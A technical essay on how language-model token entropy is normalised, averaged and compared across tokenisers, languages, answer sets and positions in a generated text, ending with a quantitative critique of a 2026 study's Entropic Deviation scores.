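Dividing entropy by the log of the vocabulary size nearly removes a 12% difference between Llama 3 and Mixtral. But it increases the difference between Llama 3 and Gemma 3 from 2% to 8%, because Gemma's tokens are slightly shorter on this text even though its vocabulary is twice as large as Llama's.

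Two tokenisers with the same vocabulary size can also cut text very differently. *SuperBPE* (2025) extends BPE to tokens that span several words. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of this approach for the language model Trinity Large and puts the saving at about 29% of the tokens in English text. If the vocabulary size and the total entropy of the text stay the same, 29% fewer tokens means 41% more entropy per token. Normalised entropy also rises by 41%, because the divisor is the same for both tokenisers.

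### Entropy per character or byte

The simplest remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of by log V. By Shannon's rule for successive choices, the entropies of the two tokens in the 100-word example add up to the entropy of the word. If the words have five letters each, both models have an entropy of 0.92 nats per character. For a longer text of N tokens and B bytes,

entropy per byte = (N / B) × mean token entropy

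*Byte Language Models* (2026) uses the same conversion for surprisal on a reference text, dividing by log 2 to get bits per byte. *MDL-Calibrated Significance-Gain Pair Encoding* (2026), which compares tokenisers, uses bits per character as its main measure and treats perplexity as secondary because perplexity depends on the tokeniser. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), 1,732 tokens correspond to 8,192 bytes, or 4.73 bytes per token. At that ratio, a mean token entropy of 2 nats is 0.42 nats, or 0.61 bits, per byte.

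*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) applied the conversion to four models with different tokenisers and nine collections of English text. The average token length depended on both the model and the text. OLMo 2's tokens averaged 4.79 characters on web pages but 3.93 on poetry from Project Gutenberg. Each combination of model and text therefore requires its own conversion factor. On web pages, three of the models had almost identical surprisal per character once the context exceeded about 1,000 characters.

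Entropy and surprisal also agreed closely at long contexts in three of the models. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose entropy was consistently below its surprisal. Both figures use the same number of characters per token, so the tokeniser cannot explain the gap.

Many researchers call bits per byte "tokeniser-independent". Schaeffer and Koyejo disagree, because untrained models get different scores depending on their tokeniser. They prove that this is unavoidable. When the untrained models of two tokenisers make different predictions about text, no measure can do all of the following:

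- give the best expected score only to the true distribution of text
- give the same score to models that assign the same probability to every text
- give the same score to all untrained models

Bits per byte fails only the last of these. Surprisal divided by log V passes the last but fails the second, as normalised entropy does in the 100-word example. Entropy per byte is suitable for measuring how uncertain a model is about a stretch of text, and normalised entropy for measuring how far the model is from a uniform choice over its own tokens.

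Dividing entropy per byte by its maximum gives normalised entropy again, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a text of B bytes split into N tokens from a vocabulary of size V, that maximum is (N / B) × log V, so the N / B cancels. Dividing instead by log 256, the entropy of a uniform choice of one byte, would keep the values comparable across tokenisers, but a nearly uniform model could then score above 1 on text with short tokens.

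### Other ways to compare models

Taylor and McCoy convert perplexities to a common number of tokens. If model A needs n_A tokens for a text and model B needs n_B, then

adjusted perplexity of B = (perplexity of B)^(n_B / n_A)

The total surprisal of the text stays the same, but the average is now over A's tokens. With Llama 3 as the reference, Mixtral 8x7B's perplexity rises from 4.10 to 4.99, the largest change among the models tested. Gemma 3 27B's rises from 4.74 to 4.90, so the adjustment reverses the order of these two models. The same exponent applies to the effective number of choices. In the 100-word example, ten choices per token and two tokens per word give 10² = 100.

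The method assumes that a text contains the same total information however a tokeniser splits it. Taylor and McCoy acknowledge that some tokenisers may make prediction easier, and they tested only one dataset. A model can also produce the same text through several token sequences, but this calculation, like the usual per-byte one, counts only the standard sequence. Schaeffer and Koyejo conclude from a literature review that the standard sequence usually has almost all of the text's probability, with exceptions for long, complex words and text unlike the training data.

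Another option, unigram-normalised loss, divides each token's probability by the token's overall frequency before averaging the surprisal. An earlier study supported this measure by reporting a correlation of 0.989 between it and bits per character. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that nearly all of the correlation came from comparing models of different sizes, because larger models did better on both measures. When they removed the average difference between sizes, the correlation fell to 0.057. Two measures meant to correct for the tokeniser can therefore rank the same models differently.

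Comparing only models that share a tokeniser avoids most of these problems. A base model and the aligned model made from it usually share one. Models with the same tokeniser have the same log V, so dividing by it changes neither the order of their entropies nor the ratio between them, and the plain entropy in nats is just as informative.

Ratios within a family also allow some comparison between families. Suppose training reduces the 100 equally likely words to 25. If the tokeniser splits each word into two tokens, with five equally likely options for each after training, entropy per token falls from 2.303 to 1.609 nats. If each word is one token, it falls from 4.605 to 3.219 nats. Entropy falls by 30% in both cases. The ratio is less reliable if training also changes the kind of text the model writes, since the average token length may then change.

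*Ask a Local* (2025), which compares several models to find made-up content, also measures each model against its own baseline. It rescales each model's perplexities so that those for the question's words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then applies the same rescaling to the answer. This assumes the question should be about equally predictable for every model.

### Languages

The same difficulty arises when a single model works in several languages. Some languages need up to 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content, according to research that Schaeffer and Koyejo review. Suppose a sentence has a total entropy of 60 nats in each of two languages, but takes 20 tokens in the first and 60 in the second. The average entropy per token is then 3 nats in the first language and 1 nat in the second. With V = 128,256, the normalised entropies are 0.26 and 0.09. Dividing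 by log V does not correct the difference, because the model uses the same vocabulary for both languages. Hryszko's comparison of five languages uses averages per token, so it may have this problem.

Characters and bytes are less helpful units for comparisons across languages than within English. A Chinese character usually carries more meaning than a Latin letter, and the standard UTF-8 encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese characters. Schaeffer and Koyejo describe one solution, which is to use translations of the same text and divide every language's total by the number of characters in the English version. The result still depends on the quality of the translations.

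Training a separate tokeniser for each language doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports that no choice of BPE vocabulary sizes gave even roughly equal token counts across a random sample of ten languages. Nearly equal counts were possible with SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span words.

### Normalising over a set of answers

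When a question has a fixed set of k answers, the entropy can be computed over just those answers and divided by log k. The usual method is to label the answers A, B, C and so on, take the probabilities of the label tokens, and rescale them to sum to 1.

This measures something different from entropy over the whole vocabulary. Let m be the total probability of the answer labels before rescaling. Shannon's rule gives

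H = h(m) + m × H_options + (1 − m) × H_others

where h(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) is the entropy of whether the model gives a label at all, and the other two terms are the entropies among the labels and among all other tokens, each after rescaling. Suppose four labels share a total probability of 0.9 equally, and 40 other tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally. The total entropy is 0.325 + 1.248 + 0.369 = 1.942 nats. With V = 128,256, the normalised entropy is 0.17, which looks fairly concentrated. Over the four options it is 1, because the model has no preference among them.

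Rescaling can also hide that a model is unlikely to answer in the expected form. If A has a probability of 0.018 and the other three labels share 0.002 equally, the normalised entropy over the options is 0.31, suggesting a fairly clear preference for A, but the model would produce one of the labels only 2% of the time. Any report of entropy over options should therefore include m, the total probability of the labels.

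When a task fixes the k possible answers in advance and the question is how strongly the model prefers one of them, it is better to compute entropy over those answers than over the full vocabulary. This removes vocabulary size from the calculation, and using single-token labels removes most differences in how tokenisers split the answers. Normalising over the possible answers also puts questions with different numbers of options on the same scale, which is why *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) does it. If every question has the same number of options, dividing by log k only changes the units. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) uses unnormalised entropy over the seven responses in a personality test, along with the gap between the two highest probabilities.

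Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, compared several measures with how much people disagreed on 38 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Entropy over the whole vocabulary matched human disagreement poorly, while entropy over the ten most probable tokens matched it best. They also calculated entropy over the answer labels without rescaling the probabilities, so the result depends on m as well as on the model's preference among the answers.

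Even with rescaling, low entropy may reflect a preference for a label rather than an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models. People split almost evenly on some questions and nearly all agreed on others, but each base model's normalised entropy varied much less between questions. All the models had a substantial bias involving the label A. Averaging each model's probabilities over different orders of the answers raised the base models' normalised entropy to nearly 1. However, a model that always chose A with certainty would also score 1 after this averaging. Reporting the entropy for each order separately would distinguish such a model from one that is undecided every time.

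One minus normalised entropy over the options is not the probability that the answer is right. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a model that chooses among user-defined options and reports this score as its "confidence". On 1,040 synthetic test items, the score averaged 0.469, while Laya was right 68.8% of the time. The top option's probability averaged 0.718, much closer to the accuracy. The score ranked answers by reliability almost as well as that probability did, so the problem was mainly its scale.

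The scale also changes with the number of options. If the top option has a probability of 0.7 and the others share the rest equally, the score is 0.25 with three options and 0.46 with twelve. In Khan and Misri's data, the average score was 0.299 on multiple-choice questions with three to five options and 0.943 on those with twelve, although accuracy was similar, at 68.7% and 72.2%. Only part of this gap comes from the formula, since the average top probability also rose, from 0.633 to 0.947. A threshold that works for one number of options may still fail for another.

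If the answers are words or phrases instead of labels, tokenisation matters again. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, note that one version of the language model BERT has a single token for "Togo" while another splits it in two. RoBERTa, a related model, splits 88% of the names of 194 UN member countries. Comparing only the probabilities of first tokens would therefore treat the same answer differently in different models. They instead put each answer into a complete sentence and add up the log probabilities of all the sentence's tokens.

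In their illustration, the total log-probabilities for four possible capitals of Uganda are −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. Taking exponentials and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.26, 0.07 and 0.02, and a normalised entropy of 0.64. Models that assign the same probabilities to these sentences get the same result however many tokens they use. Longer answers can still be at a disadvantage, particularly in weak models. Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that a model that gives every token the same probability always ranks the answer with the fewest tokens highest.

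## Averaging over a generated sequence

A generated answer has from a few to many thousands of positions, each with its own next-token distribution. The usual summary is the mean of their entropies. It is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because most positions have almost no entropy and a few have a lot.

### The procedure

To score a text, a researcher records the next-token distribution at every position as the model generates it, calculates the entropy H of each distribution, averages these entropies to get the mean token entropy, and divides that by log V. Dividing each entropy by log V before averaging gives the same score, because V is the same at every position.

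LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.token_entropy*, part of a software library for estimating language models' uncertainty, takes a plain average of the entropies at all positions. It works only with "white-box" models, whose probabilities the user can read in full. A companion function returns the entropies one by one and leaves out the last position, where a finished text normally has its end-of-text token. Including that position hardly changes the mean for a long text, but it halves the mean for a one-token answer followed by an end-of-text token that the model is certain of.

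Entropy can also be calculated before or after the sampler adjusts the distribution. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calculates it after applying the temperature. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, calculate it after truncation as well, because the sampler draws from the truncated distribution.

An average over several texts can give equal weight to each text or to each token. If a 10-token text averages 2 nats per token and a 90-token text averages 0.5, the overall mean is 1.25 nats with the first method and 0.65 with the second.

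### From positions to the whole output

Shannon's rule for successive choices, also known as the chain rule, connects the entropies at single positions to the entropy of the whole output. Let Hₜ be the entropy at position t of a sampled text of N tokens, and let E be the average over all the texts the model could generate, weighted by their probabilities. Then

H(whole output) = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N]

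For example, suppose a model gives two-token answers. The first token is A with probability 0.2 or B with probability 0.8. After A, the second token is certain, and after B, it is one of four equally likely tokens. The model therefore has five possible answers, each with probability 0.2, and the entropy of the whole output is log 5, or 1.609 nats.

The first position has an entropy of 0.500 nats. The second has an entropy of 0 after A and 1.386 after B. The entropies along a sampled answer therefore add up to 0.500 if it starts with A and 1.887 if it starts with B. The entropy of the distribution over complete answers, 1.609, differs from both sums but equals their average weighted by the probabilities of A and B: 0.2 × 0.500 + 0.8 × 1.887 = 1.609.

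One sample gives the entropies along only one path, and a longer text doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose that a model responds to a prompt half the time by reciting a memorised poem, at 0.05 nats per token, and half the time by writing a new story of the same length, at 2 nats per token. The average over both kinds of text is 1.025 nats per token, but no single text will have a mean near that value, however long it is, and only repeated sampling will show both kinds.

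### Averaging before or after the exponential

The exponential of the mean token entropy is the branching factor. Yang and colleagues derive it by treating generation as a tree in which each token choice selects a branch. The exponential of the whole output's entropy is the effective number of outputs. A tree with B branches at every step has B^N endpoints after N steps, so setting B^N equal to the effective number of outputs gives

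B = exp(H(whole output) / N)

In the two-token example, the branching factor B is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. B also equals V raised to the power of the mean normalised entropy.

Averaging the effective number of choices, exp(H), over positions gives a different answer from averaging the entropies and then exponentiating. Suppose one position is certain and the next has 100 equally likely tokens. Their entropies are 0 and 4.605 nats, with a mean of 2.303, so exp(mean H) is 10. The mean of exp(H) is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. There are 100 possible two-token outputs, which matches 10² but not 50.5². In general, exp(mean H) is the geometric mean of the effective numbers of choices, which never exceeds their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the right one here because the numbers of choices at successive positions multiply.

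For each prompt, Yang and colleagues average the entropies of the sampled texts and take the exponential to get a branching factor. They then average the branching factors over prompts. Two prompts with branching factors of 2 and 8 give 5, whereas averaging the entropies over prompts before taking the exponential would give 4. They also divide each text's total entropy by its length, so short texts count as much as long ones. When lengths vary, multiplying the average entropy per token by the average length may not give the entropy of the whole output.

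### Surprisal as a substitute for entropy

Researchers often average the surprisal of the chosen tokens instead of the entropies, because surprisal requires only one probability per position, not the full distribution. For long texts sampled from the model, the two averages are nearly equal. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) proves this without assuming that tokens are independent or that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout. Yang and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof.

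Let Zₜ be the surprisal of the token chosen at position t, minus the entropy there. Entropy is the average surprisal, so Zₜ averages zero whatever the preceding text is. By the time the model chooses a token, all the earlier differences are fixed, so they cannot help predict whether the next one will be positive or negative. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each variance is at most C, then

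Var((Z₁ + … + Z_N) / N) ≤ C / N

The typical gap between average surprisal and average entropy therefore shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence length. For the distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.57 nats. If every position had this distribution, the standard deviation of average surprisal would be 0.057 nats after 100 tokens and 0.0057 nats after 10,000.

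Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling from the 100 most probable tokens. In every text the models generated, average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy. The proof doesn't cover text from other sources, where the averages could differ. For an article from *Harper's Magazine*, Llama's average surprisal was several standard deviations above its average entropy. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which the model had evidently memorised, the average entropy was only 0.11 bits (0.076 nats) per token, and the average surprisal was several standard deviations below that.

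The tokens must also be sampled at random from the distribution whose entropy is being estimated. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, whose surprisal is never above the entropy. With the four probabilities above, the surprisal would be 0.693 nats at every position, while the entropy is 1.213 nats.

For short texts, exact entropies are the safer choice. Yang and colleagues use them below a threshold length and surprisal above it, and recommend a threshold of 20 to 50 tokens. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) makes the equivalent change for KL divergence by replacing the sampled value at each position with its exact expected value given the preceding text. This lowers the variance and keeps the estimate correct on average. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, apply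 this method to entropy and also report much lower variance. But the improvement is not guaranteed for every distribution over whole outputs. In the two-token example, all five answers have the same total surprisal, 1.609 nats, while their summed entropies vary between 0.500 and 1.887.

Yang and colleagues found that their entropy estimate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose as they increased the number of sampled answers from 4 to 64, and concluded that small samples underestimate entropy. However, an average over independent samples has the same expected value for any sample size, so it is unbiased. A more likely problem is that a few rare paths have very high entropy. Most small samples would miss those paths and underestimate the entropy, while an occasional one would include such a path and greatly overestimate it.

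### A few positions hold most of the entropy

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports that 50.64% of tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats and only 20% had entropy above 0.672. These figures come from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, answering questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University sampled the answers at temperature 1 and collected more than a million tokens.

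The two thresholds put limits on the mean. The top fifth of positions contributes at least 0.2 × 0.672 = 0.134 nats, the middle positions at least 0.003, and the lowest half at most 0.005. The mean is therefore at least 0.137 nats, more than 13 times the median. The lowest half accounts for less than 4% of the total entropy, and the top fifth for at least 39%. The true share of the top fifth is probably much larger, because it would be as low as 39% only if all its positions were close to the threshold and nearly all the middle ones were just below it.

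High-entropy positions often began a new step in the reasoning. Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". The researchers named them forking tokens, because the reasoning can continue in several directions from there.

To test this interpretation, they set one temperature for the forking tokens (positions with an entropy above 0.672 nats) and another for all other positions. They varied one temperature while keeping the other at 1, and measured accuracy on the same competition questions. Lowering the temperature at the forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense, and raising it at the forking tokens gave much better results.

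The experiment is good evidence that randomness is more useful at high-entropy positions than at the rest, but weaker evidence that each of these positions is a fork in the reasoning. A choice between "thus" and "so" can have high entropy without changing the argument. There were also four times as many low-entropy positions, so raising the temperature there gave the model many more chances to make a mistake.

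The same study found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, in which a program checks a model's answers and training rewards the correct ones. Normally every token in an answer contributes to the training update. Using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 55.8% to 63.5% on the 2024 competition and from 45.6% to 56.7% on the 2025 one. It made little difference for Qwen3-8B, but using only the other four-fifths made that model much worse. When the researchers compared a 14B model's entropy on the same texts before and after training, 86.67% of the positions in the top fifth were the same. Most of the change in entropy happened at these positions, so a change in the mean may come from a small part of the text.

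### Different texts with the same mean

In the first of three example texts, 95 of the 100 tokens are certain and the other five are each chosen from ten equally likely tokens. The entropies add up to 5 × log 10 = 11.51 nats, so the mean is 0.115 nats. The second text has 100 slightly uncertain tokens. At each position, one token has a probability of 0.9755 and another has 0.0245, which also gives an entropy of 0.115 nats. The third text is the first with 100 tokens of fixed boilerplate added, such as a standard disclaimer. The table compares all three, with V = 128,256 and with choices that don't depend on earlier ones.

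| | Five ten-way choices | 100 slightly uncertain tokens | Five ten-way choices plus boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Sum of entropies (nats) | 11.51 | 11.51 | 11.51 |
| Mean token entropy (nats) | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.058 |
| Mean normalised entropy | 0.0098 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| Branching factor | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Effective number of outputs | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
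| Median entropy (nats) | 0 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Highest entropy (nats) | 2.30 | 0.115 | 2.30 |
| Chance that two samples are identical | 0.001% | 0.75% | 0.001% |

The first two texts have the same mean, but repeated samples of them would vary in quite different ways. The text with five ten-way choices has 100,000 equally likely versions. In the text with 100 slightly uncertain tokens, one version appears 8% of the time, and a typical sample differs from it in only two or three places.

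The boilerplate halves the mean entropy, but the model can still give all the same answers. A model that begins every reply with the same polite sentence will seem more concentrated than one that doesn't, even if their answers are equally varied. The same problem affects any comparison between short and long answers, or between code with a lot of fixed syntax and ordinary prose.

The order of the choices doesn't affect the mean either. Yang and colleagues compare two cases with two-token texts. In one, each token is an even choice between two options. In the other, the first token is an even choice among four options and the second is certain. Both cases have four possible outputs and a branching factor of 2, but in the second case the first token determines the whole text.

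### What to report alongside the mean

The sum of the entropies, averaged over many samples, measures how many different texts the model could produce. Adding boilerplate doesn't change this sum, but it grows with each additional uncertain token, so it should be reported with the length. Different wordings of the same answer also count as different outputs.

Percentiles show whether the entropy is spread out or concentrated in a few positions, but the usual choices may not be high enough. In the text with five ten-way choices, even the 90th percentile is zero, so the 99th percentile or the maximum is more informative. Reporting the share of positions whose entropy exceeds a threshold also helps, as long as the threshold is in nats and the same for all texts.

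The third useful addition is a curve of entropy by position, averaged over many samples. The treatment of finished texts can change this curve. Suppose half of a model's answers are lists that average 0.2 nats per token and end after 50 tokens, and the other half are stories that average 1.5 nats and continue for much longer. For the first 50 tokens, the curve is at 0.85. After that, it rises to 1.5 if it includes only unfinished texts, although neither kind of text has changed. If finished texts count as having zero entropy, it falls to 0.75. Plotting the number of unfinished texts next to the curve makes such effects visible, as does plotting a separate curve for each group of texts of similar length.

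### Whether entropy rises or falls along a text

Two studies from 2025 disagree about how entropy changes as a model generates text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang found that entropy per step increased in base models. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually decreased in both base and aligned models.

| | Rising entropy per step | Falling branching factor |
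|---|---|---|
| Models | Base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters | Mainly base and aligned models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters |
| Starting text | The first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, story or program by a person, with the task description for stories and programs | Prompts for exam questions, stories, news, writing with banned words, and random strings |
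| Sampling | Temperature 1, no truncation | Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.9 |
| Samples | 5,000 per model and dataset, up to 1,024 tokens each | 50 per prompt, up to 1,024 tokens each for stories |
| Probabilities measured | Full distribution | Distribution after truncation |

In the first study, the models' average surprisal on human-written text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. Their entropy on text they generated started near that level and then rose above it. (The later discussion of calibration covers the size of this gap.) On Wikipedia passages and stories, entropy rose by similar amounts in larger and smaller models, but on code it rose less in larger models.

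Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors. A model occasionally samples a rare token, which then becomes part of the text it has to continue. The model has seen little training text of that kind, so its next predictions are less certain, and further odd tokens become more likely. In a simplified version of this process, each step has a small probability q of derailing the text, and a derailed text has C more nats of entropy per token. The average entropy at step t is then approximately

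H₀ + q × t × C

where H₀ is the entropy before any derailment. If q is 1 in 5,000 and C is 3 nats, the average is about 0.3 nats higher by token 500, although 90% of the texts have not derailed. A rising mean may therefore come from a small number of texts that have turned into gibberish, which percentiles at each position would reveal. Samples from Qwen2.5-14B do include such texts. Those with a mean entropy around 2.5 nats were mostly readable, while one at 7.6 nats was a jumble of letters, symbols and fragments of code.

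In the second study, the branching factor usually fell smoothly over the course of a text. It started much lower in aligned models than in base models, but it fell in both. It also fell after prompts of random characters, which give the model no topic or plot to follow.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the decline depended on the model's own preceding text. They replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens, let the model continue, and compared the branching factor with that of an ordinary output at the same position. In three pairs of base and aligned models, the branching factor rose sharply where the random tokens ended, then generally fell again as the model wrote more. The pattern was less clear for one aligned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose branching factor varied only between about 1.1 and 1.4.

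This rules out that entropy falls simply because a position is late in the text. The researchers also conclude that the decline comes from the model conditioning on its own output. The evidence for that is less direct, because the replacement tokens not only came from outside the model but also made no sense. Replacing the opening with a coherent passage by a person or another model would separate the two explanations.

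A second test introduced new information midway through a task. In one version, a robot was carrying a fragile package to a packing station. A message then reported either that everything was going to plan or that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable. The bad news and a message of random characters both generally led to a higher branching factor than the good news. The effect was smaller in more heavily aligned models, and sometimes almost zero.

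Yang and colleagues also argue that a low branching factor late in a text means the model has committed to one line of reasoning. They cut off a reasoning model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens, sampled new endings, and found that accuracy dropped sharply. But if the beginnings and the new endings both come from the model's ordinary distribution, the combined texts are distributed like uninterrupted answers, so average accuracy should not change. The drop must have another cause, such as different sampling settings or a selective choice of beginnings, so it is weak evidence of commitment.

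### Truncation as a possible explanation

Both studies included Llama 2 and Llama 3 base models, so model family alone can't explain why one curve rises and the other falls. Truncation is a more likely reason, because sampling with p = 0.9 excludes the rare tokens that, according to Cao and colleagues, derail a text.

An older experiment in *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) supports this explanation. It used the smallest version of GPT-2 to generate text with different amounts of truncation. With small values of k or p, average surprisal fell as the text got longer, and the model began to repeat itself. With large values, surprisal rose and the text became incoherent. Changing the truncation alone therefore reversed the trend within one model. The experiment measured surprisal under the model's full distribution, so the fall was not just a result of measuring a truncated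 one.

The same explanation may hold for the Llama models, but this is still an inference. GPT-2 is much smaller and older, and the value of p at which the trend reverses may differ between models. The two 2025 studies also differ in ways unrelated to derailment, including the measurement itself. When a single token has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p with p = 0.9 removes all the others, and the entropy after truncation is zero. As a text becomes more predictable, more positions reach this floor, while any growth in the removed tail has no effect on the branching factor.

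The starting text could also matter. When a model begins a story from a short prompt, the characters, setting and style are still open, and each one that is settled narrows what can follow. After 128 tokens of an existing story, many of them are already settled, so an early fall in entropy may be over before the measurement starts. To separate these explanations, researchers could run the same model on the same prompts with p = 0.9 and p = 1, and record the entropy at each position before and after truncation.

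A curve can also fall for more than one reason. Basu and colleagues found that the share of repeated tokens rose almost linearly as average surprisal fell, largely regardless of the sampling method. In GPT-2, repetition of whole sentences nearly disappeared once surprisal exceeded about 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) per token. Among the low-entropy samples from Qwen2.5-14B, Cao and colleagues show a numbered list of storms, at 0.55 nats per token, and an encyclopedia entry about an episode of *The Office*, at 0.07. The first is predictable because of its repetitive format, and the second probably because the model had memorised it. A well-reasoned answer that is close to its conclusion can look the same in both the mean and the curve, so it is worth reading some of the texts.

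## Checking the Entropic Deviation measurements of 2026

Hryszko concluded from the concentration scores, or Entropic Deviation, of 31,200 generated texts that a model's weights limit how random its output can be. The transformer scores look too low for models that write readable text, and the spread of those scores suggests a fault in the data.

### What the study did and found

The main experiment used three aligned transformers (Gemma-2 27B, Qwen-2.5 32B and Llama-3.3 70B) and one base model, Mamba2-2.7B. A pilot used three smaller transformers. Transformers, the standard design, compare each token directly with earlier ones, while Mamba2, a state space model, carries forward a running summary of the text.

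Four of the nine prompt categories were meaningful: Wikipedia excerpts, news, fiction and code. The other five were meant to carry almost no meaning: empty strings, random characters, nonsense syllables, stubs such as "The", and instructions to produce random tokens. Hryszko generated one text of about 500 tokens from each prompt at each of three temperatures (0.7, 1.0 and 1.3). Hryszko reports recording every logit at every position and averages the scores over each text.

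| | Three transformers | Mamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, meaningful prompts | 0.338 | 0.670 |
| Mean score, meaningless prompts | 0.297 | 0.620 |
| Average standard deviation within a text | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Effect of raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 | Almost none | Falls from 0.796 to 0.440 |

The transformers scored about 88% as high on meaningless prompts as on meaningful ones, and Mamba2 scored 93% as high. Hryszko infers that most of the concentration comes from the weights and calls the score on meaningless prompts a "randomness floor" that no prompt can bring down to zero. In a further experiment with Wikipedia prompts in five languages, Qwen-2.5 scored lowest on English (0.329), followed by Japanese (0.388), Chinese (0.395), Polish (0.401) and Arabic (0.408).

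The paper lists several weaknesses. Alignment may have contributed to the floor, since all three main transformers are aligned models. Their similar scores could also come from shared training data. Mamba2 is the only state space model tested, and Qwen is the only model tested in several languages. An "empty" prompt still contains a token that marks the start of the text. All the models ran with weights compressed to about four bits each, which may shift the probabilities slightly.

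An earlier version, *Entropic Deviation as a Measure of Systematic Non-Randomness* (2026), covers the 7,200 pilot texts. It calls its findings preliminary because every prompt was encyclopedic, narrative or code-related. It reports consistent temperature effects across the three pilot transformers, whereas the later version describes transformers as nearly unaffected by temperature. Both versions name a public repository for the code. No correction or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

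### Converting the scores to choices

The table converts the scores of four of the models on meaningful prompts to entropies and effective numbers of choices.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Score | Entropy (nats) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 256,000 | 0.341 | 8.21 | 3,700 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 152,000 | 0.333 | 7.96 | 2,900 |
| Llama-3 8B (pilot) | 128,000 | 0.238 | 8.96 | 7,800 |
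| Mamba2-2.7B | 50,000 | 0.670 | 3.57 | 36 |

Mamba2's 36 choices are plausible for a small base model sampled at temperatures up to 1.3. The transformer figures are too high for models writing ordinary text, because text at 8 nats per token would look like random words and fragments. Among the Qwen2.5-14B samples that Cao and colleagues published, the one averaging 7.6 nats was a jumble of letters and symbols.

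Other entropy measurements of similar models are far lower. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Qwen3-8B's mean entropy would have been only 2.6 nats even if the distributions at the highest-entropy fifth of positions had all been uniform over the whole vocabulary. Those texts were mathematical reasoning, which is more predictable than fiction, so story writing is a better comparison.

Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 4.05 for a base model writing stories and 2.17 after two kinds of preference training. They used top-p truncation with p = 0.9, which lowers the entropy, but only by a limited amount because the removed tokens have a total probability of at most 0.1. By Shannon's rule for successive choices, those tokens can add at most 0.325 nats for the choice between kept and removed tokens, plus 0.1 × log V for the choice among the removed ones. With V = 256,000, the total is 1.57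 nats. The mean entropy before truncation was therefore at most about 3.0 nats for the base model and 2.4 nats for the trained ones, or 20 and 11 effective choices. Differences in prompts and sampling could explain some of the gap between these figures and 3,000, but hardly all of it.

### A spread close to the maximum

The standard deviation gives a separate reason for doubt, one that doesn't depend on comparisons with other studies. Let x be the score at one position and m the mean score. Since x lies between 0 and 1, x² is never larger than x, so the average of x² is at most m. The variance is the average of x² minus m², which gives

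standard deviation ≤ √(m(1 − m))

For m = 0.338, the limit is 0.473, which the scores reach only if each is exactly 0 or 1. The reported 0.44 is close to this limit.

The two published figures also limit how many scores can lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If x is a score and m is the mean score, the average of x(1 − x) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance, or 0.224 − 0.194 = 0.030. Any score between 0.2 and 0.8 has an x(1 − x) of at least 0.16, so at most 0.030/0.16, or 19%, of positions can have scores in that range.

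Most of the others must be near 0, because the mean is low. For a score x between 0 and 1, 6x − 5x² is never negative, and it is at least 1 when x is 0.2 or more. Its average is therefore an upper limit on the share of scores of 0.2 or more. That average is 6 × 0.338 − 5 × 0.308 = 0.49, so at least about half of all positions must have scored below 0.2. With Qwen's vocabulary, a score below 0.2 means an entropy of over 9.5 nats, or more than about 14,000 effective choices. These limits still hold when 0.44 is an average over many texts, and they become tighter if that average includes the meaningless prompts, whose mean is lower.

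No model could write readable text with 14,000 effective choices at half of its positions. Gibberish would not explain the measurements well either. The 7.6-nat jumble from Qwen2.5-14B corresponds to a score of 0.36, in the middle range that the spread nearly rules out. Models should also degenerate into gibberish much less often at a temperature of 0.7 than at 1.3, yet the transformers' scores barely changed.

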